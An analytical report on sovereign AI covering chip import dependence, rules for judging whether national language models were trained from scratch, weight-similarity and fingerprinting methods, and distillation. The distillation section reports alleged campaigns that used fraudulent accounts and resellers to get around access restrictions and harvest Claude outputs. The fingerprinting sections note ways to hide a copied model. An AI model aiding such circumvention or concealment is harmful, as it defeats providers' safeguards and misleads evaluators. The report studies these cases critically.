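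That overstates the Korean share, because some of the HBM may be Micron's and Korean memory plants use imported materials. If we assume that Korean plants supply three-quarters of the memory and that 70% of what they charge is value added in Korea, the Korean part of the rack is 26% × 0.75 × 0.7, or about 14%, and the imported share of the programme is 72%.

Even the 26% is probably too high for this purpose. As PC Gamer points out, Morgan Stanley's estimates seem to represent what cloud companies pay, so they probably include Nvidia's markup on each part as well as what the memory makers receive. Bernstein's forecasts allow a rough check. It expects the newest HBM to cost $53 per gigabyte in 2027, and each accelerator has 288 gigabytes, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Pushes Memory Costs Higher*. That comes to about $15,300 of HBM per accelerator, or 12% of the accelerator's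 $126,000 share of a $9.1 million rack. This leaves out the ordinary memory attached to the rack's other processors. At 12%, and with the same two assumptions, the imported share of the programme is 78%.

Memory makes up a much larger share of Nvidia's costs than of its prices. Digital Citizen reports that memory is about 62% of the estimated cost of a superchip. TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, cites an estimate of 29% for a whole system, whose parts would cost $2.1 million. If the system sells for $7.8 million, nearly three-quarters of the price pays for design, software, assembly and profit. Korean memory makers can therefore supply most of the expensive parts and still receive a small share of what the Korean government spends.

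Private money also complicates the calculation, because participating companies have to match the state's investment. In October, an opposition lawmaker put the programme at 5 trillion won from the state and 11 trillion from private investors, according to 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정*. The state-funded chips would be only 24% of that 16 trillion won. But the private investors may buy Nvidia chips as well, so the lower share is not evidence of greater independence.

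### Huawei's Ascend 910C

Korea's budget shows its reliance on Nvidia, but Huawei's reliance on foreign suppliers is harder to see because the Ascend 910C is a Chinese design that a Chinese company sells as an alternative to Nvidia's chips. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (October 2025) reported what the Canadian firm TechInsights found when it took several 910Cs apart. The dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, came from TSMC, and other components came from Samsung and SK Hynix, including an older generation of HBM. A teardown shows only what is inside the samples, and other 910Cs contain dies from SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer.

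Huawei could keep using foreign parts under export controls because it had stockpiled them. The best-known estimate, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts its stock of TSMC dies at more than 2.9 million (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*). That would be enough for about 1.45 million 910C chips, which use two dies each. China had also obtained about 13 million stacks of HBM, enough for 1.6 million chips at eight stacks each.

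Samsung supplied 11.4 million of those stacks directly, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of US memory controls in December 2024 and their enforcement. The stockpiles of dies and HBM stacks match quite closely, but the HBM was harder to replace. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to be able to make millions of dies a year by 2026, but CXMT, China's main memory maker, to produce only about 2 million HBM stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips.

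Huawei's newer chips are supposed to solve this problem. Its Ascend 950 comes in two versions, each with memory that Huawei says is its own. TrendForce, citing Chinese reports, says the first version, the 950PR, launched in early 2026 with 112 gigabytes of Huawei's memory, and that SMIC makes it on a process roughly comparable to the 5-nanometre class. Epoch AI puts the memory at 128 gigabytes. If these accounts are right, both the dies and the memory may now be Chinese.

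There is still little evidence that the memory is made domestically. It carries Huawei's brand, but according to TrendForce, the company has not disclosed where or how it is manufactured. Chinese chipmakers have also turned to the grey market for foreign HBM, typically at several times the normal price, which they would be unlikely to pay if domestic memory were plentiful.

Production plans raise the same doubt. According to the Chinese reports, Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of the older 910Cs in 2026, which would need 4.8 million HBM stacks. That is more than twice the Chinese output that Patel and colleagues had forecast, before counting any memory for the 950. Either CXMT produced much more than they forecast, or Huawei still had foreign stacks from its stockpile or the grey market, or Huawei will miss its target. The reports describe 600,000 as double the 2025 figure, but Patel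 and colleagues estimated 653,000 for 2025, so the two figures for that year differ by about a factor of two.

### How a high content share can mislead

Suppose, using invented figures, that a Huawei 910C sells for 100. The foreign dies, made by TSMC, cost 10, the foreign memory 15 and other imported parts 5. The remaining 70 pays for Huawei's design, Chinese assembly and testing, and profit, so domestic content is 70%. If SMIC's dies replace TSMC's and all their value is Chinese, domestic content rises to 80%. Such percentages can suggest that China has largely mastered the product, even though Huawei can't finish a single 910C without the imported memory. Other figures would lead to the same problem.

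Memory is a critical subsystem, a part that the product cannot work without and that has few or no alternative suppliers. Imported engines play the same role in many countries' "domestic" fighter aircraft. Domestic content weights every part by its price, so a critical subsystem barely affects the score if it is cheap.

Price changes also affect the score, even when the country's abilities stay the same. If grey-market dealers triple the price of memory from 15 to 45 and Huawei passes the increase on to customers, the chip costs 130 and domestic content falls from 70% to 54%. If Huawei instead raises its own profit by 30, domestic content rises to 77%.

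### The share of output lost

A second measure deals with this directly by asking how much less a country would produce if it couldn't get a particular input. Call this share the withholding loss:

L = 1 − Q_w / Q_0

Q_0 is output over a chosen period with normal supplies, and Q_w is output over the same period without new foreign supplies of the input. If each product needs a fixed number n of the part, and the country has a stock S and can make D of its own, then

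Q_w = (S + D) / n, up to a maximum of Q_0

If Huawei's stock of foreign memory has run out by 2026, S is 0. With D at 2 million stacks and n at 8 stacks per chip, Huawei can make 250,000 chips that year. Patel and colleagues give a range with a maximum of 300,000, and estimate that Huawei could make over 5 million with unlimited memory. Even at that maximum, the memory shortage reduces output by at least 94%, though memory accounts for 15% of the invented price.

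The estimated loss for 2025 is much smaller, at 31%. Patel and colleagues forecast 805,000 Ascend chips for that year, compared with 1,175,000 if Huawei had enough memory for all its dies. Huawei depended on foreign memory at least as much in 2025, but the stockpile hid much of that dependence. An analyst who saw only the rising production figures that year might have concluded that China no longer needed Korean memory.

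For the Korean programme, the relevant output is training compute. According to 최, Vera Rubin trains models up to six times as fast as the previous generation, Blackwell, so 10,000 Vera Rubin accelerators would do the work of up to 60,000 Blackwells. The government has already obtained more than 30,000 accelerators for public and private users. If Nvidia cancelled the order and officials could move 15,000 of these to the programme, the programme would still lose 75% of its planned compute, assuming the full sixfold speedup and that all 15,000 were Blackwells.

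| Withheld input | Share of value or spending | Share of output lost |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign memory for Ascend chips, 2025 | 15% (invented) | 31% |
| Foreign memory for Ascend chips, 2026 | 15% (invented) | at least 94% |
| TSMC dies for Ascend chips, 2026 | 10% (invented) | close to 0 |
| Nvidia accelerators for the Korean programme, before delivery | up to 83% | about 75% |

For Korea, the two measures give much the same result, because the programme spends most of its money on what it most needs. For Huawei, they give completely different results. TSMC's dies and Samsung's memory cost about the same, but by 2026 a Chinese factory could replace the dies, while none could supply enough memory to replace Samsung's.

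Withholding losses don't add up to 100%, because several inputs can each stop production on their own. They are also less reliable than domestic content, which an accountant can work out from invoices. The 94% depends on a forecast from September 2025 and on a baseline of 5 million chips, far more than Huawei has ever produced. Chinese reports give a lower 2026 target of 1.6 million Ascend units. Against that target, the loss would be 81% if "units" means finished chips, and about 63% if CXMT also made twice as much memory as Patel and colleagues forecast.

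The length of the period considered matters just as much. CXMT stockpiled years' worth of equipment in 2024, and SMIC can use Dutch lithography machines it already owns, so withholding new equipment would reduce their output only slightly in the first year. Over five years, it could prevent both from expanding. Measures of domestic content would not capture this dependence either, because the machines are capital goods.

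A data centre can also depend on foreign parts outside its accelerators. Huawei sells a system of 384 linked Ascend chips, and Patel and colleagues believe that TSMC made both the switches that connect them and Huawei's newer data-centre processors for shell companies. If so, an entirely Chinese accelerator could still be part of a system that China can't build by itself.

Applying the measure to Nvidia, Korea's supplier, shows that the dependence also runs the other way. If Korean plants make three-quarters of Nvidia's HBM, as assumed above, Nvidia could lose up to three-quarters of its output without them, at least until Micron expanded. The Korean government looks like an ordinary customer in its own budget, but one of the few parts Nvidia can't quickly replace is made in Korea. Using that as leverage would be costly, because Samsung and SK Hynix are private companies and would be giving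 up sales to one of their largest customers.

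## Whether a national model was trained from scratch, adapted or distilled

TechInsights found TSMC's silicon in Huawei's accelerators by taking several of them apart. A language model's origin is harder to establish because the model is a file of numbers with no maker's marks. Two models can have the same size and test scores even if one team trained every weight itself and the other downloaded a foreign model and renamed it.

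### Grades of origin

A model consists of weights and an architecture, which is the arrangement of layers and the connections between them. Developers of open-weight models usually publish the architecture, so a competent team can copy it quickly. Training useful weights takes months of computing and a lot of practical knowledge about data and failed runs. The table is ordered roughly from the least demanding work to the most.

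| Origin | What the team did | What this proves about the team |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed | Released or deployed another developer's weights almost unchanged | It can run a large model |
| Fine-tuned | Trained existing weights on example answers | It can prepare data and change a model's behaviour |
| Further pre-trained | Continued next-token training on a large amount of new text | It can also assemble a corpus and manage a longer training run |
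| Borrowed component | Trained the main model but took one part, with its weights, from elsewhere | It can build most of a model, though perhaps not that part |
| Borrowed architecture | Copied a published design and trained new weights | It can carry out the whole training process |
| Own architecture | Designed the model and trained new weights | It can also do research on model design |

A model counts as trained from scratch if its weights start as random numbers, whether its architecture is original or borrowed. Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, has no row of its own because a team can combine it with any of the approaches in the table.

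A company can move between grades within a few years. Upstage, a Korean start-up, built its 2023 SOLAR model on the weights of Mistral-7B, a French model, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Solar*. By January 2026 it had trained a model with about 100 billion weights from scratch. The model's size matters too, because a team that can train a small model may not be able to keep a training run stable on thousands of accelerators.

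### How many countries start from foreign weights

CNAS counted about 63 government-backed model projects in June 2026. Of these, 21 train a model from scratch and 25 name the model they build on, which leaves at least 17 that disclose neither. Meta's Llama is the base for 14 of the 25, and Mistral's models and Google's Gemma are the next most common bases. About three-fifths of the foreign bases are American.

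It is unclear whether training from scratch is becoming more common. In August, CNAS put the from-scratch share at about 40% of all model projects, "a new high", but 21 out of 63 is a third. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a post by one of the index's co-authors on the blog consensusdrift, gives an earlier breakdown. In January the index listed 50 model projects, of which 17 trained from scratch, 19 adapted an existing model and four did both. Including those four, 21 projects, or 42%, trained from scratch. The 40% may therefore be an old figure, and the share may have fallen as the list grew. The research firm Counterpoint, using a different sample, classes 56% of sovereign language models as adapted, according to Middle East AI News' *Falcon H1 tops new global sovereign AI index*.

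About two-thirds of the from-scratch models are small, with fewer than 70 billion weights, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion. Countries that adapt a foreign model can start from a much stronger one, but they need a new base whenever they want to catch up. Saudi Arabia's ALLaM and Chile's Latam-GPT are both built on Meta's Llama, and Meta has said that its newer Muse Spark model is unsuitable for open release in its current form. ALLaM and Latam-GPT will keep working, but their developers may have to find a different supplier for the next version.

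CNAS's labels don't capture some of the distinctions in the table. CNAS counts any project that trains new base weights as "trained from scratch". It has no separate labels for a borrowed component or architecture, and its "compressed" label covers distillation only when distillation is the main disclosed change to an existing model. A model could therefore count as trained from scratch in the index and still fail a stricter national test, as one did in South Korea.

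### The Korean rule and Naver's encoder

In June 2025, South Korea's science ministry launched a competition to develop national models with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). The ministry initially selected five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver Cloud and NC AI.

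The ministry asked for a domestic model whose developers had done everything from design to pre-training, and ruled out fine-tuned versions of foreign models (Digital Today). The call for proposals also required models to have no licensing problems involving other companies' work. But the ministry hadn't defined "from scratch" in detail. An official said in January 2026 that there was no global standard for it (The Asia Business Daily, *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models*).

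By then the missing definition had become a problem for Naver. Its entry, HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think, was the only one of the five that could process images, video and sound. Its vision encoder, a module that turns pictures into numbers the language model can use, had weights from Alibaba's Qwen, which made up about 12% of the whole model's weights. Naver compared the encoder to an optic nerve and the main model to a brain. It said it had its own vision technology but had chosen Alibaba's for quality and stability.

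On 15 January the ministry excluded Naver, although its model had passed the benchmark tests. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, said a team must start with initialised weights and develop them through its own training. He accepted that developers often use outside encoders, but objected that Naver had left Alibaba's encoder "frozen", with its weights unchanged. He said a team should not be "free-riding on someone else's training experience", according to the transcript in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project as Naver Cloud Fails* (2026).

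This left a gap in the rule, because a team that trained the same encoder a little further would no longer have frozen weights but would still have started from Alibaba's. Ryu promised more specific standards, with scores based on how much of the training a team had done itself. By August, each team had to develop its model independently, from architecture design through training, according to Money Today's *National AI team's second-round selection looms* (2026).

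Some Korean researchers think the ministry chose the wrong test. Lee Kyung-jeon, a professor at Kyung Hee University, argues that Korea need not insist on training from scratch if it has the right to modify and operate a model independently. The London think tank Chatham House takes a position between Lee's and the ministry's. It considers foreign open models much better for middle powers than foreign closed ones, but warns that relying on the open ones may still be a form of dependence.

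Lee's test is better for a hospital or a tax office that wants to keep its model running. A permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 is irrevocable for copies already released, so if Alibaba changed Qwen's licence, as Naver's critics feared, it could withhold only future versions. The ministry's test is more useful for judging whether Korean engineers could make the next encoder, because rights to a model are much weaker evidence of that. But it examines only the model a team submits, and Naver may well have been able to build its own encoder even though it used Qwen's.

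### What the second round measured

Motif Technologies, a start-up, joined after an additional call for teams. With about 30 developers and some 700 accelerators from the state, it trained a model with 314 billion weights in about five months, according to 서 (2026), in *'독파모' 참여 모티프 "글로벌 AI 평가서 오픈소스 3위권 진입*. The finished version, Motif 3, scored 47 in August 2026 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of coding, science, office work, factual accuracy and other skills. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, reports that this was the highest score from any country except the United States and China. The ministry eliminated Motif five days later.

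Kim (2026), in *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*, gives the full results, which the ministry released after Motif asked for them:

| Category (maximum points) | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG AI Research | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (25) | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 11.9 |
| Korean government benchmark (15) | 13.4 | 13.3 | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Ten outside experts (35) | 29.3 | 29.1 | 29.5 | 27.1 |
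| 49 AI start-up executives (15) | 11.6 | 10.8 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| 185 members of the public (10) | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
| Total (100) | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 |

The ministry divided each index score by four, so Motif's 16-point lead over LG shrank to 4.1 points. Motif then scored 4.8 points lower than LG across the two user evaluations. Without those evaluations, Motif would have come second and LG last. The executives rated websites that the teams had provided, so they were judging a product as well as a model. Motif complained that people may prefer famous companies when they know who made each model.

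No category measured origin directly. The experts checked separately that each model met a minimum standard of independence, and points were mostly for performance, usefulness and plans. SK Telecom's higher total is therefore weak evidence that it knows more than Motif about building models. Motif's team of 30 scored 47 on an international index, so it probably knows a great deal, unless it trained its model for the test. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis whether it had, and the company replied that it had found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting (Kim (2026), in *Reason for AAII No. 1 Motif's Elimination*).

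Even Motif's design is partly foreign. The evaluators praised it for developing its own architecture, but Raschka reports in *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* that the preview version takes some elements from DeepSeek V4 and adds a new way of filtering noise from the attention layers. Upstage's second-round model uses a type of layer from Moonshot's Kimi. This borrowing doesn't make either model a copy, since engineers everywhere learn from published designs, but it does make "own architecture" a matter of degree.

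### 47 points and the 95% target

Anthropic's Claude Opus led the index in August with 63 points, followed by the same company's Fable 5 with 62 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 with 61. Motif 3's score was 75% of Claude Opus's.

Money Today's *Second round of the extended match* (2026) reports that, according to the government, a model would have needed more than 57 points to reach the 95% target. But 95% of 63 is 59.85, and 57 is 95% of 60. The ministry may have used an older leading score, or it may have started from GPT 5.6's score of 61, 95% of which is 57.95. Motif missed the target either way, by about 13 points if the threshold was 59.85 and by ten if it was 57.

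It was also too early to say that the project had missed its target. The plan gave two finalists another year, starting in 2027, to reach 95%. The ministry now expects to choose the finalists in February, according to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026). Officials have acknowledged that rapid progress abroad has changed the competition, and have planned the separate 4.7 trillion won frontier programme in response.

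A percentage of the leader's index score is a poor measure of distance from the frontier because it depends on how hard the tests are. If Artificial Analysis added nine easy tests on which both Motif 3 and Claude Opus scored 95, and weighted all tests equally, their overall scores would become 71 and 79. Motif would then reach 90% of the leader's score without having improved.

### The accusation against Upstage

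On 1 January 2026 Ko Seok-hyun, head of the Korean company Sionic AI, posted that Upstage had derived its Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. If true, this would have broken the competition's central rule. Ko had compared the two models' LayerNorm weights and found them 96.8% similar in some places, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*.

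LayerNorm is a step that keeps the signals inside a model at a manageable size. It multiplies each signal by a learned weight, and these weights normally start at 1. Ko's measure was cosine similarity, which treats two lists of weights, a and b, as arrows and asks how closely they point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

If the values in both lists are independent but have the same mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average of aᵢbᵢ is μ² and the average of aᵢ² is μ² + σ². Over a long list, the similarity is then

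cos ≈ μ² / (μ² + σ²)

With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, this comes to 1 / 1.04, or about 0.96. Two unrelated models can therefore look 96% similar just because their weights are all positive and cluster around the same value.

Correlation avoids this problem by first subtracting each list's mean, so that only the pattern of variation around the mean counts. It should be close to zero for independent lists. Each layer of Solar and GLM has 4,096 of these weights, so chance alone would typically produce a correlation of about ±0.016 (1/√4096).

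Ko's company, Sionic AI, later did this calculation. Its *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* gives the original similarity as 0.99. It reports an average cosine similarity of 0.95 between Solar and GLM, but an average correlation of only 0.01. As a control, the analysis includes Phi, which Microsoft developed independently. Phi's cosine similarity with both Solar and GLM is about 0.99 in the most similar layers, so Ko's original method would have suggested that Microsoft had copied too. For INTELLECT-3, which its developers did fine-tune from GLM, both measures are close to 1.

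The day after the post, before this analysis was available, Upstage invited industry experts to a session in Seoul, broadcast live on YouTube, and showed them the model's training records. Ko apologised the next day. He had published his claim before cross-checking it, which he planned to do later. Comparing the model with one unrelated model would probably have exposed the mistake.

The low correlation does not rule out copying by Upstage. The LayerNorm weights in the comparison are less than 0.0002% of the model, and a copier could reset them and keep the rest. Upstage did borrow from GLM's architecture, since the published code for Solar Open extends GLM's code. According to an unnamed industry source in The Asia Business Daily's *"Reference Allowed"... Government Proposes a Compromise*, all five first-round teams started by looking at Chinese architectures. The main evidence that Upstage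 trained its own weights is therefore the training records.

### Training records and fingerprints

The ministry has since asked applicants for loss logs, which record how badly a model predicts the next token throughout training. An untrained model gives almost equal probability to every token in its vocabulary, so its loss starts at about the natural logarithm of the vocabulary's size. Upstage's newer model has a vocabulary of 196,608 tokens, so its loss should start near 12.2. A model that begins with trained weights and the same vocabulary would typically start at around 2.

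A dishonest team could invent a loss log, however, since it is only a list of numbers. Intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, are much harder to fake. An inspector can check that the first checkpoint is uncorrelated with any foreign model, then restart training from a later one and check whether the result closely matches the next. This requires the team's data and code and some computing time, though checking a few short stretches would take far less than repeating the whole run.

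If a developer won't cooperate, outsiders need another way to determine a model's origin. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) defines the task as deciding whether a suspect model was derived from a known base model or trained independently. When both models' weights are public, the simplest approach is to compare them. Sionic AI recommends two methods, HuRef and REEF. HuRef uses the directions of a model's weight vectors, because fine-tuning changes these very little. REEF compares the models' internal responses to the same inputs.

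Other methods need only the suspect model's answers. *SRAF* (2025) looks for odd strings of text that make Llama-2 and its descendants give a particular reply. It reports a false-match rate below 5% in nearly all tests on eight unrelated model families. The highest rate for Llama-3.1, a later Meta model with a related architecture but different weights, was 6%. One version of the method stopped working when characters were missing from the text, so a company hiding a copy could try to filter its users' prompts.

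A developer can also plant fingerprints in a model before releasing it, by training it to give unusual answers to certain questions. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) tested 1,024 fingerprints on 14 public models that didn't contain them. Most of these models had a probability well below 0.1 of giving the planted answer. Even at 0.1, an unrelated model would give five or more of ten planted answers only about once in 600 tries, if the answers are independent. Fine-tuning can erase some fingerprints, so using several is safer.

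A fingerprint test with a low error rate can still make many mistakes in a large search. If an analyst compared 60 national models with ten popular base models, using a test that wrongly reports a match 5% of the time, the 600 comparisons would produce about 30 false matches. Fingerprints are therefore best used to decide which developers to ask for training records.

### Rakuten AI 3.0

In March 2026 the Japanese internet company Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0, which it called Japan's largest high-performance AI model. The government's GENIAC programme had paid part of the training cost. Rakuten (2026) gave the model's size as about 700 billion weights. It credited "the best from the open source community" along with its own data, engineering and research, but did not name a base model.

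Users soon found a likely base for Rakuten's model, DeepSeek V3. The model's configuration file, which tells other software how to load it, contains the term "deepseek_v3", according to Coinlive. The Taiwanese technology site KOCPC reports that the settings match those of DeepSeek V3. Rakuten's model card lists 671 billion weights, with 37 billion active for each token, the same as DeepSeek V3.

A matching configuration proves only that Rakuten borrowed the architecture, as Upstage did with GLM. But other evidence suggests that Rakuten used DeepSeek's weights too. Rakuten (2025) said that it had trained a much smaller model, with 1.5 billion weights, "from scratch". In its 2026 announcement, the company said only that the new model had been "fine-tuned" since its unveiling in December. Rakuten had also built an earlier model, RakutenAI-7B, on Mistral's weights, and extended the vocabulary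 to handle Japanese more efficiently, according to the model's page at Nvidia. Both Rakuten AI 3.0 and DeepSeek V3 are open-weight, so anyone with enough storage could settle the question by correlating their weights.

The licence caused a separate argument. KOCPC says that Rakuten removed DeepSeek's MIT licence, which allows almost any use as long as the original copyright notice stays, and released the model under an Apache 2.0 licence. Rakuten later added a NOTICE file, where Apache releases usually credit earlier work. It doesn't appear to have explained publicly why it left out the credit. Its obligations depend on which version it used, because DeepSeek adopted the MIT licence for V3 with an update in March 2025 (SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek releases improved V3 model under MIT license* (2025)).

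If the weights did come from DeepSeek, Rakuten has shown that it can adapt a very large model to Japanese, which is valuable to its customers. Japan also has a model that it can run and modify without DeepSeek's permission. But the claim to be Japan's largest model depends on the number of weights, which would then be the result of DeepSeek's training run and would not show whether Rakuten could carry out one of its own.

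### Distillation as a hidden import

A team can train every weight itself and still get part of its model's ability from abroad through distillation. In the simplest form, the team sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to reproduce the answers. It can also ask for step-by-step reasoning, or use the stronger model to grade the weaker one's answers during reinforcement learning. Developers legitimately distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

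A distilled model has new weights, so comparing them with the stronger model's weights doesn't reveal the distillation. The loss log would also look normal. Even an honest account of the training data may not show whether a model was distilled. For example, CNAS's entry for SK Telecom's A.X K1 lists synthetic data in the training corpus but doesn't identify the model that produced it.

In February 2026 two American developers accused Chinese companies of distilling their models without permission. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributes over 150,000 to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to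 Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax.

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it says the three companies used services that resell access. It linked the accounts to the companies through internet addresses, payment patterns and other records. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

These are Anthropic's claims, and outsiders can't test its attribution because it has not published the underlying records and its report doesn't include a reply from any of the three companies. Anthropic also competes with them and supports export controls on chips, so it has commercial and political reasons to emphasise their dependence on American models. It says their progress depends "in significant part" on these models but doesn't measure how much.

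Distillation from 16 million exchanges can't replace pre-training, in which a model acquires most of its language and general knowledge. If we assume 5,000 tokens per exchange, the exchanges come to roughly 80 billion tokens, of which DeepSeek's share would be 0.75 billion. Upstage pre-trained *Solar Open 2 250B* on about 12 trillion tokens, 150 times as many as in all the exchanges combined.

In post-training, by contrast, a few million good examples can greatly improve how well a model writes code or uses tools, which are the abilities Anthropic says Moonshot and MiniMax targeted. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges could have supplied a large part of its post-training data, while DeepSeek's 150,000 could have helped only with narrower tasks.

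There is weak evidence that other things matter more to a model's quality than the number of exchanges collected from Claude. MiniMax had collected almost 90 times as many exchanges as DeepSeek by Anthropic's count, but in July 2026 서 placed MiniMax M3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in the same group on the Artificial Analysis index. The evidence is weak because the counts cover only the use of Claude that Anthropic detected, and the models on the index came out months later. A proper measurement would compare two versions of one model, trained with and without the foreign answers, and only the Chinese companies could do this.

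A measure of domestic content would miss this import almost entirely, because at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 80 billion tokens would cost $800,000, a trivial part of a frontier developer's budget. If access to the foreign model ended, a company would keep whatever its own model had already learned. But it would have to find the next improvement itself, and its earlier test scores would not indicate whether it could.

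A developer who wants to prove that someone has distilled its model can mark the outputs in advance. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) describes subtle patterns in a model's answers that remain detectable in another model trained on those answers. The test has a mathematical upper limit on its rate of false accusations, which the paper checked in 100 trials with GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The method detected distillation more reliably than an older marking method. But it can't detect distillation from the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported unless Claude's answers were already marked.

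## What licensed weapons production taught about building at home

A model's training records show what one team did in one project, but not whether the country will depend less on foreign technology in its next one. AI is too young to offer many examples of countries that have reduced that dependence, but combat aircraft have a longer history. Many countries began with licensed production, making a foreign design at home with the designer's permission, drawings and help. Japan, South Korea and China went on to put much more of their own engineering into their fighters. India has built Soviet and Russian fighters for decades and still depends heavily on foreign designs.

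### Steps from maintenance to design

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Global Arms Trade* (1991), a study for the US Congress, describes a path that most new arms producers follow. They import finished weapons, then assemble foreign kits and make components, and eventually design weapons that still contain imported technology such as avionics.

For aircraft, this path has roughly seven steps. Mechanics learn to maintain imported aircraft. A local factory then assembles aircraft from kits, starts making simple parts such as panels, and later makes most parts. Next, engineers modify the foreign design, for example by giving it a larger wing. They then design a new aircraft around an imported engine and radar, and finally design the engine and radar too.

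A factory can make 90% of an aircraft by following somebody else's drawings. To enlarge the wing, the factory's engineers have to know what loads the original designers expected and how a larger wing will affect the controls, and the drawings may not explain either. A modified design is therefore much better evidence of know-how than a further rise in the share of parts made at home.

Krause (1992), in *Dependent production and exports in the third tier*, thinks that late starters rarely get beyond the third tier of arms producers. A country belongs to this tier if its weapons are far behind the frontier, if it can make only one or two sophisticated ones, or if it keeps importing critical subsystems and learns little beyond copying. A country could therefore make nearly all of a fighter's airframe and still be in the third tier.

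### SIPRI's measure of self-reliance

Researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) tried to measure how far countries have come. Béraud-Sudreau, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Arms-Production Capabilities in the Indo-Pacific Region*, studied 12 governments and ranked 11 of them, leaving out Viet Nam for lack of data. They combined three indicators:

- the shares of major arms acquired in 2016–20 that were locally designed (D) or made under licence (L), weighted by military value instead of price
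- arms companies' sales, measured both by the country's share of sales among the region's 50 largest firms (S₁) and by the total sales of its own three largest (S₂)
- projects to develop uncrewed boats and submarines (U), as a sample of newer technology

Each component runs from 0 to 100, and the score is

score = D + 0.5L + S₁ + S₂ + 0.25U

The highest possible score is 375. The table gives the actual shares of arms acquired, before rescaling, and the final score.

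| Country | Imported complete | Made under licence | Locally designed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2% | 7% | 92% | 330 |
| Japan | 10% | 16% | 74% | 131 |
| South Korea | 37% | 20% | 44% | 92 |
| India | 26% | 58% | 16% | 90 |

South Korea and India have almost the same score, although South Korea's share of local designs is nearly three times as high. India gets over 40 of its 90 points for licensed production, while South Korea gets only about 15 that way. Without those points, South Korea would lead by roughly 77 to 49. China's lead comes mostly from the size of its companies, whose sales account for 200 of its 330 points.

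The measure also provides little information about subsystems. SIPRI counts a weapon as domestic if the design is local, even if it has foreign components, so a Chinese fighter with a Russian engine counts fully as Chinese. Similarly, South Korea's largest destroyers use the American Aegis combat system. Béraud-Sudreau and colleagues acknowledge that their indicators don't fully capture components or the ability to integrate them.

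They also use five stages of arms production that the defence analyst Richard Bitzinger and colleagues set out in 2011: simple weapons such as small arms, large industries with limited research, emerging industrial complexes, advanced production in a few niches, and advanced production of everything. Only China is at the last stage. Japan and South Korea have advanced niches, while India has a large, broad industry that lacks sophisticated research. The stages separate South Korea from India more clearly than the scores do, but assigning one stage to a whole country hides big differences between products. In 2016–20, all of South Korea's new armoured vehicles were local designs, compared with 28% of its aircraft.

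### Four aircraft histories

| Country | Licence | Later designs | Local work | What stayed foreign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | F-15J, 1978 | F-2, flew 1995 | About 60% of planned F-2 production by value | Critical engine technology |
| South Korea | KF-16, 1991 | T-50, flew 2002; KF-21, flew 2022 | Factories made 72 of 120 KF-16s, beyond assembling kits | Engine designs |
| India | Su-30MKI, 2000 | Tejas, flew 2001 | Plan to make 114 of 140 Su-30MKIs from raw materials, later cut to 60 | The engine and radar of the Tejas |
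| China | Su-27, 1996 | J-11B, mid-2000s | From Russian kits to a Chinese-built version | Many engines until about 2020 |

Japan had made American F-4s and designed a simpler fighter of its own, the F-1, before Mitsubishi Heavy Industries began making the F-15. In the mid-1980s Japan wanted to design the F-1's replacement alone, while the United States wanted to sell it a finished aircraft. According to a report by Congress's audit office, GAO's *U.S.-Japan Fighter Aircraft* (1997), the two governments compromised in 1988 on a Japanese version of the F-16, which became the F-2. Japan paid for everything, and American companies were to get about 40% of the work.

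Mitsubishi enlarged the F-16's wings by about 25%, made them from composite materials using its own process, and lengthened the fuselage to hold more fuel. Japanese companies developed the radar and the mission computer. GAO's *U.S.-Japan FS-X Codevelopment* reports that earlier agreements to make F-16s abroad had released only data on operations, maintenance and production, but that Japan also received some design data. The US government still limited access to sensitive software source code and engine design data, according to a summary of GAO's *U.S.-Japan Codevelopment*.

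The engine shows that a country's share of production can rise without adding much capability. Japan's engine maker was to build 60% of it on average and up to 76% by the end of production. But GAO found that the company would gain no significant new capability, because the United States withheld the critical technologies and the technology it did release was roughly equivalent to what Japan had already received for the F-15J. Officials expected a much larger gain in systems integration, which means making the radar, weapons, computers and airframe work together.

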